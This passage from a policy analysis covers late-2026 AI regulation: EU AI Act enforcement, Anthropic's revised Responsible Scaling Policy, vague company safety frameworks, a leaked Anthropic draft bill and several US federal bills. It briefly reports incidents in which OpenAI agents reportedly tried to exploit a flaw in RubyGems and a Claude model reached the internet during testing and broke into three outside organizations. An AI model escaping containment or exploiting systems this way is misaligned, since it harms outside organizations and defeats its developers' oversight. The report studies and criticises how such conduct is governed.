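The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to take corrective measures and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the smallest company that California's SB 53 treats as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue, the EU maximum is at least fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

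The Commission first used these powers in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it still doesn't answer.

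Incident reporting has worked better in the EU than in California, but not reliably. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, which California had found to be below its reporting threshold. It did not report an incident in May in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the EU AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

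*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests to Anthropic followed its disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

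Any case may depend on the Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases.

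The models attacked real organizations, but neither company had meant its test to leave the laboratory, so these hardly count as real-world tests. The Commission's case would probably be easier for any model that was already on sale. By signing the Code, both companies also promised to manage risks throughout development, but that may not be enough, because the Commission can't fine a company for breaking the Code unless it also breaks the Act. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the models companies sell but has much less power over the tests in which models escaped.

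## Can a law work if companies write the rules they must follow?

Such a law can force a company to follow its own safety rules, which a voluntary policy can't. But the company still decides how strict those rules are and can weaken them later, and the law gives no one the power to stop a dangerous release. By June 2026, Anthropic itself had concluded that requiring companies to publish their rules was no longer enough. It then drafted a federal bill that safety advocates thought was far too weak.

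### Companies may set weak standards

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in November 2026 that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of tests (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Two months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, calling for any federal law to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

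The rules companies have written so far are fairly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

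The scores are weak evidence of how dangerous any company is, because the study graded companies' written commitments, not their conduct. Campos, who co-wrote the study, had argued in 2023 that Anthropic's policy should follow established risk management, so a low grade by that standard was no surprise. The comparison between companies is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by using practices already in other companies' documents.

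The best reply to this objection is that officials don't know the right standards either. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but didn't know exactly what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. That is a good reason to let companies write the first draft, but a weaker reason to accept whatever they write. A regulator could hold each company to the best of the others' policies, as Anthropic suggested in 2024. Even then, the best practices for analyzing and evaluating risk would together score only 39%, so someone other than the companies would have to supply the rest.

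### Companies can rewrite their policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's RSP implied that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still lists capability thresholds, but the company's own plans can fall well short of what it recommends for the whole industry. Suppose a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards to more uses of the model, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways an attack could happen. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team would not become significantly more likely to cause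 a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the old commitment. One is a risk report, due every three to six months, on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and whether the benefits justify that danger. The other is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments.

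The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers. An outside review is required if a model can largely automate AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

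Karnofsky argues that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well in advance. He also expects risk reports to be more honest if an alarming conclusion doesn't automatically force the company to stop. When asked what message the change would send to regulators, he agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

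Williams and Freund, who wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. They preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they valued the new reports. But they noticed that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards it could relax if rivals fell short, and now starts with weaker ones it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

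Other critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy bound the company. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, even though the policy contained an escape clause. Karnofsky also wishes the original policy had not suggested unilateral commitments so strongly, though he says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

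Later changes have been smaller, and some have made the policy stricter. But Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. The July version makes clear that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. That may be right, but the same threshold helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory, so Anthropic can change when others must check its work.

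The case for letting companies revise their policies is that early rules are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin that the company later decided was more precise than the science could support. SB 53 at least makes companies justify their changes in public. A law could go further and require a regulator's consent before a company weakens its policy. Mistakes would take longer to fix, but a company could no longer drop a promise on its own just because keeping it had become a burden.

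### Why vague promises are safer

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will spend 50 hours attacking each model before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first company's experts stop after 45 hours, it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million under SB 53. The second company could stop after five hours and might avoid a penalty by arguing that five was appropriate.

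OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by relying on wording that it admitted was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues found vagueness in frameworks that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect, so enforcement of the law can't have caused it. But the law gives companies little reason to be clearer now.

Larger fines alone would make this problem worse, because they would make specific promises riskier for companies without making vague ones any riskier. The law would also have to require precision, as SB 1047 would have done and the EU Code does for its main risk tiers. Public pressure may help, since a company with an obviously empty framework could lose staff or customers, but it is a weak substitute for a legal requirement.

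### Disclosure does not stop a release

Under SB 53, a company could publish an accurate account of a dangerous model, follow its own framework and still release the model. The EU Code leaves the company to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Supporters of disclosure reply that it produces the evidence for better laws. Amodei says this was why Anthropic asked for transparency first. The argument works only if governments act once the evidence arrives. By June 2026, he thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside his essay, concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

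Anthropic now wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would still publish a safety framework, but would also have to publish risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their work. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

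Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt, or override, state safety laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and that states should remain free to regulate other matters, such as child safety.

The proposal came closer to what Williams and Freund had asked for earlier in the year. They had pointed out that if competitors kept Anthropic from acting safely alone, then by its own logic it should push harder for regulation that bound them all.

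### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and it was much more cautious about blocking models than the June proposal had sounded. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

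These figures match those in California's law, and the Hugging Face hack did not meet them. A model that had just broken into another company could probably stay on the market unless the government showed that something far worse was imminent.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than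 it already was.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the June proposal into legislative language but didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds too. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency but also to apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the power.

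Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and have the company challenge the order quickly in court. A government could abuse this power to threaten a company it disliked, but a court can still protect the company after a temporary block. A mistaken block would lose the company some sales, while requiring officials to win in court first would leave the public exposed during the case if the danger were real. For irreversible harms, Mowshowitz has the better argument, provided the court review is fast.

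Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law that went well beyond the draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
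- Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensing would answer Bullock's complaint, and the power to block internal use would cover models that a company never sells. Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" before any block but did not say how much proof the government would need. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public.

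### Would stricter rules protect the largest companies?

Some people suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to serve itself. Others worry about innovation. Zoe Lofgren feared that SB 1047 would discourage developers from releasing models openly, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said the EU Code went too far. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage new work.

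Anthropic's June proposal addresses part of this objection by exempting small companies. It would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. But a company just above those thresholds would need much the same evaluators and security as a far richer rival. An industry-wide speed limit could also make it harder for companies that are behind to catch up. However, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model, which could be Anthropic.

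The leaked draft raises the opposite suspicion. Hashim thought it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety, because the bill required too little of the company. Both suspicions are reasonable when a company proposes rules for itself, but neither shows whether a particular rule is good.

### What the federal bills keep and replace

For most of 2026, federal proposals offered national rules in exchange for overriding state ones. A draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September combined preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December, the main bills would have left stronger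 state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act probably keeps the most from the RSP. The July version required companies to have risk-management frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, which leaves companies more room to choose their own. But companies would no longer make the final decision on release, and independent organizations would verify their models.

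Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act keeps the RSP's principle that a dangerous model should not go on sale until it has passed a safety check, but a developer would need a license to release an advanced model instead of making that decision itself. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

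The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, would still require companies to have safety frameworks. But the government would set the standards that models must meet, and its own evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. In a new use of one part of the RSP, the Commerce Department's AI testing center could make a company state a limit on how fast its models' capabilities grow and then stick to it. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.
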